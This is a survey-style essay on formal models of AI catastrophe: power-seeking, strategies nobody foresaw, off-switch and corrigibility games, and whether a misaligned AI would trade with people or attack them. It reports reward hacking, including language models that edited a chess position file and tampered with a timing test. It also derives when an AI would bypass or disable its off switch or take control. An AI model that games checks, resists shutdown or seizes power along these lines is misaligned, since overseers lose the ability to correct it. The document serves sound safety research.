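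The prediction becomes firmer when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost with certainty. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent values such power at 0.99 and a failed attempt to gain it at 0. If it values not trying at 0.6, it will try even with a 39% chance of failure. If it values not trying at 0.95, it will try only if the chance of failure is below about 4%. So an agent that already expects to get most of what it wants will try to take power only if it is very likely to succeed.

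Thorstad's point about the bank robbery is that an agent can find power useful and still not go to extremes to get it. Tarsney's result gives us more reason to expect extremes from an agent that cares only about outcomes, expects little from cooperation and could probably win. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seizing power would refuse even then. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect such an aversion than an attraction to power, but developers can try to train an agent to have the aversion.

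Recent work makes more modest claims about convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as something that lowers an AI's payoff whatever its goal. It uses the convergence literature only as supporting evidence and acknowledges that Gallow found biases rather than guarantees.

### Damage to the environment

According to Kovarik and colleagues, a model is informative only if the agent in it can dismantle almost everything. For the argument's next step, people in the model must also depend on what the agent dismantles. The models above represent little of this.

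| Model | Can things come apart? | Do people depend on them? | Where does harm to people come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Yes, the agent can burn any bit | No | The authors place people in a region and assume that their wishes are unrelated to the agent's |
| Turner and colleagues | Only if the modeller includes a state in which something is broken | No | A conjecture outside the theorems |
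| Tarsney and Gallow | No, outcomes have no parts | No | Not represented |

The model with regions comes closest to testing whether agents with most goals would take resources and disrupt their surroundings. Nobody tells the agent to burn the people's bits, so the destruction is a result of the model. But nothing in the rules connects the bits to anybody's life, so calling this harm is an interpretation.

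A small addition would make that connection. Suppose that people in the region 1010 survive as long as at least two of their four bits remain. An agent that is indifferent to them still burns all four, and they die because it took what they needed. Burning two of their bits raises the agent's score in its own region from 2 to 3, and burning all four raises it to 4. If the agent values their survival at more than 1, it burns only two bits and they survive. Valuing their survival even more would not by itself give it a reason to leave the region as it was.

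## Can a model include strategies that its author did not foresee?

The argument for extinction ends with the claim that attempts to restrain a powerful agent fail. One reason given is that the agent might do something nobody has thought of. A standard game can't represent this because it lists every action each player can take. If a restriction blocks all the dangerous actions on the list, we can prove that it works, but the proof doesn't cover actions the modeller left out.

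The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory had eliminated "surprise, the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". Schipper (2021) quotes this objection and tries to answer it in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*.

### Three ways to miss a strategy

People can miss a strategy because nobody listed it, because they thought it was impossible, or because nobody has worked out that it follows from rules they know. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the examples of Columbus and yellow fever in the table below, and *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) gives the example of chess.

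| Why people missed it | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody listed it | Columbus could not have included a new continent among the possible results of the voyage |
| They thought it impossible | French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls |
| Nobody worked it out | A chess player knows every legal move but not everything the moves lead to |

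More computation helps with chess because the rules already determine the answer. Evidence can correct a false belief that something is impossible. But no amount of computation can find an option that is missing from the list being searched. For example, a computer searching a perfect list of the sea routes known in 1491 would never have found America.

Some surprises are hard to classify, such as the row hammer attack on computers, which Kovarik and colleagues mention. In some chips, reading the same part of memory many times in quick succession changes data stored next to it, because the circuits are packed so closely. Programmers normally assume that reading one part of memory does not change the rest. An attacker can use this effect to get around a restriction that has no logical flaw.

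### Players who don't know the whole game

In a game with unawareness, players may not know about some of the moves. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with several games instead of one. The modeller's game contains every move. Each of the other games describes the situation as one player sees it at some point, including what that player thinks the other players see.

In their main example, player A can stop or continue. If A continues, player B has an ordinary move and an extra one.

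| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 1 | 1 |
| A continues, B makes the ordinary move | 0 | 2 |
| A continues, B makes the extra move | 2 | 3 |

Suppose A doesn't know about the extra move. A expects to get 0 by continuing, so A stops. If somebody then tells A about the move, A can work out that B would choose it, since 3 is more than 2. Continuing is now worth 2 to A, so A continues, although the payoffs are the same as before.

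A may also know about the move but be unsure whether B does. If B is unaware of it with probability *p*, continuing is worth 2(1 − *p*) to A, which beats stopping only if *p* is below one half. So A may stop even when both players know every move, because A doubts that B does. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has a generalised equilibrium, which treats a player with two different views of the game as two players.

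The economist Yossi Feinberg developed a similar theory by specifying what each player is aware of, what each thinks the others are aware of, and so on without end. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, 2012) avoid these endless lists by using a family of larger and smaller game trees. They also explain why unawareness can't be modeled more simply, for example by keeping the missing move or event in the game and having the unaware player give it a probability of zero.

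In one example, a decision maker must choose policy 0 or policy 1, each of which suits one state of the world. An expert who can see the state recommends a policy. Both lose 1 if the policy doesn't suit the state, and the expert loses another 10 by lying. If the decision maker has considered state 1 but thinks it impossible, hearing the expert recommend policy 1 changes their mind. Lying would make no sense for the expert, so the decision maker concludes that state 1 has occurred and follows the advice. A decision maker who has never thought of state 1 can only conclude that the expert is behaving irrationally, and so ignores a correct warning.

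Deleting the move from the game doesn't work either. In another example, one player can lend the other a car to get to a Mozart concert. If the first player refuses, the second can infer that the first expects to do better at a Bach concert, and go there too. A second player who had never heard of the Mozart concert couldn't make that inference, because they wouldn't know that the first player had refused anything.

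### What happens after a surprise

Schipper's main example is closer to the worry about AI. A principal can do a job alone or delegate it to an agent. The principal knows of two actions the agent might take and prefers either to doing the job alone. But the agent also has a third action, which gives the agent a payoff of 10 and the principal nothing. The principal delegates, the agent takes the third action, and next time the principal does the job alone.

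Earlier theories counted the first round as an equilibrium. Schipper objects that players should be able to settle into an equilibrium, and nobody would play this round twice. When players learn, they discard possibilities, but here the principal has discovered a new one. Schipper proves that, for any finite game with unawareness, some process of rational play and discovery ends in a game where the players discover nothing more.

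This result offers limited comfort about catastrophic risk. The process can end while the players still have different pictures of the game, so a long period without surprises doesn't prove that an overseer knows all the moves. The principal also gets a second turn in the model, but if the agent's third action were to kill the principal or take control permanently, the discovery would come too late to help.

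In all these theories, only the players can be surprised, because the modeller's game is assumed to contain every move. We can therefore study how an overseer goes wrong by missing a move, which a standard game doesn't allow, but someone has to think of the move before it can be included in the model.

### Leaving room for an unknown move

Players can suspect that there are moves they don't know about. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual" move, a placeholder whose consequences the player can only estimate. They compare it to how chess programs look a certain number of moves ahead and then estimate how good the position is. A country that suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon might become more willing to make peace, and a cautious player might delay a decision in the hope of learning more.

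Suppose that doing the job alone is worth 3 to the principal, and delegating it is worth 5 if the agent takes either known action. The principal believes that the agent will do something else with probability *q*, and that the result would be worth *v*. Delegating is then worth 5(1 − *q*) + *vq*. If *v* is 0, the principal should delegate as long as *q* is below 40%. If *v* is −1,000, the principal should delegate only if *q* is below about 0.2%. The calculation is exact, but it depends on the principal's estimates of *q* and *v* for an action that nobody has described.

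Karni and Vierø (2016) show how to infer such numbers from a person's choices, including the value the person places on consequences that are unimaginable now and may not exist. Their method measures how worried the person is about the unknown, but it doesn't show how much worry is justified.

### Changing beliefs when a possibility appears

Bayesian learning normally shrinks the set of possibilities. Suppose you think a robot will leave a maze by the left door with probability 50%, the middle door with probability 30%, and the right door with probability 20%. If you learn that the right door is locked, the other two probabilities rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and their ratio is still five to three.

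Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism applies the same idea when the set grows. If you discover a hatch in the ceiling and give it a probability of 10%, the probabilities of the three doors fall to 45%, 27% and 18%, and their ratios don't change. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, mainly that a discovery doesn't change a person's preferences between options that differ only in situations the person already had in mind.

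In their theory, a state of the world assigns one consequence to each act, so two acts with two possible consequences make 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence increases the number of states from 4 to 3² = 9, and the ratios between the probabilities of the original four stay the same. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four states in two, which makes 2³ = 8, and the ratios between the total probabilities of the pairs stay the same. When doctors learned how yellow fever spreads, they didn't need a new state, only to give a positive probability to one they had ruled out.

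The rule doesn't determine how likely the hatch is. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a person's initial probabilities come from either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but someone assessing a risk wants to know the probability of the new event.

Steele and Stefánsson use several examples in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* to argue that the ratios shouldn't always stay the same. In one, your partner claims to be working late, but you see them go into your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair rather than being just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you. This would explain the visit without an affair, so an affair should become less likely relative to friendship.

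Defenders of the rule could say that a person first makes room for the new possibility and then, in a separate step, learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the change into two stages, but puts the revision of what a person is aware of before any rule about probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that even a slight lack of confidence in one's original beliefs can break the pattern, and suggests that a discovery may lead a person to abandon those beliefs. This seems right for the surprises that matter most here. An overseer who finds that an AI has been communicating through an unknown channel should also reconsider what its earlier good behaviour meant.

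Past surprises may help us estimate how soon another will come. Statisticians face a similar problem with undiscovered species. In one standard rule, the chance that the next animal a naturalist catches belongs to a new species is θ/(*n* + θ), where *n* is the number caught so far and θ measures how varied the population is. If θ is 2, the chance is 20% after 8 animals and 2% after 98. A species already caught *k* times has a chance of *k*/(*n* + θ), so a new species lowers the chances of all the old ones in the same proportion. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) explains that reverse Bayesianism requires this for sampling.

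Researchers could count the new tricks that an AI finds in the same way. However, the rule assumes that the order of the catch doesn't matter, as if every animal came from the same forest. A more capable AI may find very different tricks, so counts from earlier AIs may not predict how often it will find new ones. The rule also estimates only the chance of a new trick, not whether the trick would be harmful.

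### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have long dealt with duties that nobody can fully specify in advance. When two parties agree on the delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, they don't intend to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, even if the agreement mentions neither case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that AI objectives are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Contract writers and AI designers can't think of every circumstance. Writing down all the ones they think of takes too much work, and they can't express some of them in a form that a court or a learning algorithm could apply.

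Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. After its training, somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot ignores it because the reward depends only on boxes. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would still walk around the vase, because the contract has implied terms, which courts, employers and the person's own sense of guilt enforce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on social rules from outside the objective. They don't propose building in a fixed list of values, because the right answer depends on the situation. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, but not if the patients consider the vase sacred.

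They also draw on economic theory about how to write an incomplete contract well. For example, a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary to discourage teaching to the test. By analogy, a weaker reward for speed might make a self-driving car more cooperative toward other drivers. Designers can follow this advice without knowing which shortcut a stronger reward would cause.

But implied terms protect people only if somebody notices a breach and can punish it. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to put a decision into practice. People who can't follow what a capable AI is doing may lose real authority over it even though they still have formal authority. The better-informed side can also take advantage of a gap. Heifetz and colleagues describe a model of insurance in which the insurer knows of risks that the customer has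 never considered, and in equilibrium doesn't always mention them.

### Surprises that come out of a search

A modeller can write the rules of a simulated world and let an algorithm search for strategies in it, instead of listing the strategies. The search can find strategies the modeller did not foresee, because the modeller knows all the rules but not everything that follows from them.

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The designers rewarded it for points, expecting it to race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that the agent instead scored highly by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without ever finishing the course.

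Changing a scoring rule to block one unintended strategy can allow another. The computer scientist Peter Krčah used simulated evolution to breed creatures that jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krčah then scored creatures by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some evolved into long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

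In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to exploit a flaw in the physics that let agents propel themselves without touching the floor. A seeker could stand on a box, hold on to it, and ride it to the shelter. The researchers had written the simulation's rules but hadn't known that they allowed this.

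Language models have found similar shortcuts. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported in February 2025 that it had told OpenAI's o1-preview to beat a strong chess program and given the model access to the computer running the game. In some attempts, the model edited the file that stored the position to give itself a winning one. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR described a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. Instead, the model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

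A game theorist who had solved chess completely could still have failed to predict that the AI would edit a file, because editing a file isn't a move in chess. The AI was acting on a computer, and the rules of chess describe only part of what could happen there. Any restriction that someone has proved to work inside a game-theoretic model could fail for the same reason.

These cases show that a search can find strategies that people missed, even in worlds they built themselves. People reported the cases because they were striking, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens. Whether a search finds such strategies also depends on how strong it is. The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of rounds to discover that they could ride on boxes, and a shorter experiment would have made the simulation look sound. A simulation also can't reveal an undiscovered law of physics, because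 its designers can include only the laws they know.

### Hiding part of the world from the designer

Kovarik and colleagues suggest that one person build an environment with important rules that are kept secret from the person who designs the agent. The model then meets their condition that some of its dynamics are unknown to the agent's designer. They regard an agent's use of a bug as a natural experiment of the same kind, as long as researchers treat it as a valid strategy instead of dismissing it as a fault in the simulation.

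An experiment like this could compare safeguards. Suppose a builder makes 100 worlds, each with a different hidden rule, and two designers try to keep an agent out of part of each world. One designer bans every route they think is possible. The other makes the agent stop whenever something happens that the designer's model didn't predict. If the bans fail in 60 worlds and the stopping rule fails in 10, we have some reason to prefer the stopping rule, even against hidden rules that neither designer has seen. We couldn't conclude that it would fail 10% of the time in reality, because another builder might have chosen hidden rules that were easier or harder to guard against. A human builder can also only include surprises that a human can think of, although a strong enough search might find others that the builder didn't intend.

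## Would an AI that is unsure of its objective let people switch it off?

The extinction argument holds only if every attempt to restrain the AI fails, including the simplest, switching it off. Stuart Russell disputes the view that an AI would resist this only if somebody programmed it to want to survive, because a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) turns this dispute into a game. In its model, a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone, but this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

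### Three moves

A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*. It has three moves.

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human, who knows *U*, then either allows the action, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

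A human who makes no mistakes allows the action only when *U* is positive. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of the larger of *U* and 0. A robot that decides alone gets max(E[*U*], 0), because it must choose before it knows *U*. Deferring is never worse, since max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

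*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which a robot assistant, Rob, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids the bad bookings, which have a 40% chance and an average value of −20.

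Rob defers because Alice's answer carries information about *U*. If she answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 5, and Rob would do better to book.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

Neth calculates how reliable Alice must be if Rob is more confident, with *U* anywhere from −10 to 90. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice never errs, and booking without asking is worth 40. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The next table applies the same calculation to other beliefs.

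| Rob's belief about *U* | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which Rob acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |
| Certainly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The agent in the last row is already certain, so it has nothing to learn from Alice. It is indifferent between deferring to her and bypassing her if she is perfect, and it bypasses her if there is any chance that she will wrongly say no. *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* (Benavoli and colleagues, 2025) also finds that, when the human has limited rationality, an AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

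These thresholds assume that Alice is equally likely to err whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Such a human can err much more often and the robot will still defer to her. Suppose that *U* is between −10 and 90, and that Alice gets every decision wrong when *U* is between −7 and 7 and every other decision right. She errs 14% of the time, but asking is still worth 40.01, slightly more than booking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers every possible belief and pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

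Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants defers more readily but is less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A robot with too little doubt is hard to correct. Neth points out that the game was meant to spare designers from having to write down the right objective, but if humans can make mistakes, designers have to get the robot's initial beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard. In one of Neth's examples, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. If the robot is confident that people would approve and thinks their answer might mislead it, it goes ahead without asking.

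The game also assumes that the robot can learn only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide. In the first row of the table, if Alice errs 10% of the time, asking her is worth 15.4. If Rob could learn her preferences perfectly from her old emails, bypassing her to read them would be worth 18.

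### When the robot knows more than the human

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and a shared payoff. In its main example, an AI has code that would delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

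| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, a human with version 1.0 expects −1 from running it and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. The best plan is for the AI to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, even though the human is rational and shares its interests. The human still agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

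In general, if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a variant in which the AI always asks if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, but acts without asking on one type of code if the human can see the whole number. Because the AI then asks only about the second type, being asked tells the human which type of code it is. When the human can see the whole number, knowing the type helps more than being able to veto the first type.

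Letting the AI send a few messages can also make it defer less, but the problem disappears if it can tell the human everything it knows. In the file example, a human who knew both facts would run the code only when it worked, for an average of 2, and the AI could always defer. This solution is hardest to use with a very capable AI, which might know far more than it could explain.

In the model, the human gets a higher payoff when the AI runs old code without asking, so by that measure nothing has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may not include everything people care about, including whatever they value about staying in control.

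### When the robot would rather not know

The result about deference resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Neth explains that the theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

Some agents don't meet these conditions. Designers might want an AI to pay special attention to the worst case, or to avoid assigning exact probabilities when evidence is thin. Such an AI sometimes prefers not to receive information because it might be misled. Updating correctly is also computationally hard, so a sensible AI would allow for sometimes getting it wrong. Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 and expects to misread Alice's answer 2% of the time. Rob should then book without asking, just as if Alice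 made the mistakes.

Caution about risk undermines deference only in some versions of the game. If Alice never errs and her answer takes effect automatically, asking can't turn out worse than booking or doing nothing, so even a very cautious agent has no reason not to ask. Aversion to information matters when the agent must still decide what to do after hearing her answer.

Neth also shows that wanting to learn is different from deferring. If Alice errs 2% of the time, letting her decide is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book regardless of what she says. An agent can therefore satisfy every condition of Good's theorem and still ignore the answer it hears.

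### Rewarding deference directly

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, computer scientists led by Nate Soares set out five requirements for such an AI. It must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not try to get the button pressed, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its job. These requirements are hard to meet together. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause a button press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

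*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes an agent defer to people by giving deference the most weight in its objective, rather than by relying on the agent's uncertainty. The objective has five parts. From most to least weight, they are deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. The deference part is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off without asking. Suppose the weights are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Acting without permission then loses 16 points for deference and can gain at most 13 from telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task combined, so the agent always waits.

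The proof holds no matter how often the human errs or what each side knows. But an agent that waits regardless of who holds the switch would also wait when a toddler holds it. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, for example if people approve harmful proposals. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant human who switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown.

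The paper's abstract, as published in early 2026, calls the work the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. However, Holtman had already proved in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), using a different model, that a safety layer can make highly capable agents corrigible in a large class of "non-hostile universes".

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind, and presents the separate parts as the solution. But the agent maximises their weighted sum, which is itself a single number. The impossibility result concerns environments where the agent can replace its future rewards with a larger constant, and the one-round game doesn't include that action. The one-round guarantee therefore comes from rewarding deference heavily in a game where the agent can't replace its rewards,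 and it assumes that designers can give an agent this objective.

A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary for an online forum, objected that an agent with strictly ranked priorities may attend only to the top one, since almost any action could slightly change how well it expects to satisfy that priority in future. Nayebi replied that the safety parts test only the current step, and that waiting fully passes the test for deference. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that is short-sighted in the right way.

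Nayebi's theorem about many rounds requires the agent to be short-sighted about everything. In the 2025 version, each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times roughly the sum of all the weights, where γ is the discount rate. The smallest margin is always less than a quarter of that sum, so γ must be below 1/9, and the agent must value a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of an immediate one. The upper limit on the probability of failure is proportional to the errors in training and planning, but it also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it is over 400 million times higher for ten rounds than for one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that plan well ahead, which are the main worry about shutdown.

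If attackers might have rewritten the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave. This is because attackers could make the agent misbehave exactly when some arbitrary program stops running, and no procedure can predict for every program whether it will stop. Nayebi shows that checking for misbehavior within a limited number of steps is feasible.

### What the game tests

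The off-switch game is a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed agent must resist shutdown. Rob has a goal and could bypass the switch, but does better by leaving it alone. The game also refutes the claim that an AI would resist shutdown only if somebody programmed it to want to survive. An agent that is certain of its objective and expects people to make mistakes has a reason to disable the switch even if it doesn't value its own survival.

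The game gives no evidence about whether trained systems satisfy its premises, the most important of which is that the robot wants what is best for the human. An AI with a fixed goal of its own could be very unsure what people want and still have no reason to ask them. Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why corrigibility is hard and important* goes further and argues that these mathematical problems basically don't matter for how language-model agents behave. The commenter says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, seemed capable enough to reason about avoiding shutdown, yet nobody expected it to hack into the company to prevent its own retirement. This is a fair point against treating the theorems as descriptions of that model, but it is weaker evidence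 about later systems that developers train to pursue goals over longer periods.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests trained agents in a very simple simulated world. The agent, or "child", earns a reward of its own and another for caring for others, and it can disable an overseer, the "mother", who interrupts it. By the paper's calculation, disabling her benefits the agent if the reward for care is less than about 0.82 times the agent's own reward. In all five runs of each version, agents trained with a method labelled "STOP" often disabled her when their own reward was high. Agents trained by correction almost never did. Whether agents used the opportunity to disable her therefore depended on how they were trained.

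In the series on catastrophic Goodhart, Kovarik classifies the off-switch game as a metaphor rather than an attempt at an accurate model. Its designers partly agree, since they compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma and intend it to stand for many more complicated situations. The game lacks two features on Kovarik's checklist: an outcome that represents extinction and a robot that can take its surroundings apart. It does include another, since the robot can disable the off switch that restricts it.

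How much the complaint matters depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that having a goal logically implies resisting shutdown, an unrealistic counterexample is enough to refute it. If the claim is that the AI systems companies are likely to build will resist shutdown, a counterexample has to resemble those systems, and Kovarik is right that the off-switch game was not designed to. Neth sees the same difficulty in proofs of safety, where strong assumptions may not fit real systems and little can be proved from weak ones.

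## Would a misaligned AI trade with people or attack them?

The robot in the off-switch game doesn't disable its switch because it wants what is best for people. An AI that cares nothing for people might still not attack them, if it gains more from trading with them than from taking everything they have. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have modelled this choice and reached opposite conclusions, including on whether patience makes an AI hold back or attack.

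### An AI that lives off human output

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers an AI that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson starts with people in a strong position and then weakens that position step by step.

At first, people can punish the AI for stealing, for instance by limiting its electricity. Punishing it also hurts people, so the threat is credible only if putting up with the theft would hurt them more. If the threat is credible, the AI trades.

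In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything, it gets a lot of zinc once and much less afterwards, because producers leave. It may do better by taking a moderate amount every period. This assumes that the rival would take less, which Thompson thinks could happen if the rival had less use for zinc or was more benevolent.

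In the third case there is nowhere to go. Here Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why a secure dictator taxes people instead of looting them: a ruler who ruins the population also ruins future revenue. Suppose that seizing everything gives the AI *S* now and *s* in each later period, while taxing gives it *T* in every period. If γ is its discount rate, taxing is at least as good as seizing when

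*T*/(1 − γ) ≥ *S* + γ*s*/(1 − γ),

which simplifies to γ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*). So a patient enough AI taxes. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. On this reasoning, designers who make an AI short-sighted so that it won't resist shutdown may also make it more likely to loot.

In the last case the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People respond by making just enough zinc for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, so it may pay for some in advance. For example, if buying zinc is worth 6 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 4, it pays in advance as long as its discount factor for the delay is at least 4/6, or about 0.67. But the AI in this model can't take its payment back or force people to work, and a much stronger party could presumably do both.

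Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. Some of the other outcomes are also bad. Thompson notes that the argument about taxing also applies to slavery, since a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased the slaves' output.

### When people stop being useful

The taxing argument assumes that *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that the AI gets more from taxing people than it would get each period after seizing everything. The example below, whose numbers are not Thompson's, extends the argument to cases where this assumption fails. Seizure yields 1 now and *r* in each later period, while tribute yields 0.4 in every period. Restraint is then worthwhile only if γ is at least 0.6/(1 − *r*).

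| Income per period after seizure (*r*) | Lowest discount rate at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 or more | None |

The result depends on whether the AI can replace human labour. If it needs human miners and engineers, *r* is close to 0, and even a fairly impatient AI doesn't attack. If robots can do the same work, and can also use the land and energy that people use now, *r* may well be above 0.4, in which case the AI seizes everything however patient it is.

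Thompson expects people to stay useful because of comparative advantage. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything might hire them to maintain its servers, because its own computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live. An AI short of energy, for example, would rather keep it than use it to feed a worker.

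In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) shows that even where comparative advantage exists, it may not be enough to keep people as well off as they were before AI. An AI with no concern for people never gives them a larger share of resources than the share of its output that depends on their cooperation. Suppose 10% of its output depends on them, but they need 20% of all resources to maintain their standard of living. Their work is still worth something to the AI, but no deal can both meet that need and leave the AI better off than it would be without them.

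People might need fewer resources as technology improves. In Mohseni's formula, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, a fifth as much is enough to restore the old standard. But people may earn less than their work is worth. If the AI can get the same work from several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

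Mohseni's results also show that rivalry between AIs gives people only limited protection. AIs competing for human partners will offer them more, but never more than the partners contribute. AIs that leave nothing to people keep more resources and may spread faster. If other AIs leave people 10% of their resources and monitors catch half of the AIs that leave nothing, the penalty must take at least 20% of an offender's resources to remove this advantage.

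### An AI with something to fear

The AI in Saklakov (2026), *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, has a different motive. It earns a reward in every period until people switch it off, which they do with probability *p* in each period. It can instead take control, at a one-time cost *C*, and then earn the same reward forever with no risk of shutdown. If the reward is 1, its gain from taking control is

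γ/(1 − γ) − *C* − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

With a discount rate of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward to the AI, and taking control is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore attacks unless *C*, the reward it loses by attacking, is more than about 49. If its discount rate were below about 0.91, it would cooperate even if *C* were zero.

Saklakov then adds a human authority that understands the AI's incentives. If the AI's gain is zero or more, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because either the AI attacks or people see the danger and shut it down first. Peace is possible if the gain is negative, for example because designers gave the AI a strong aversion to harming people.

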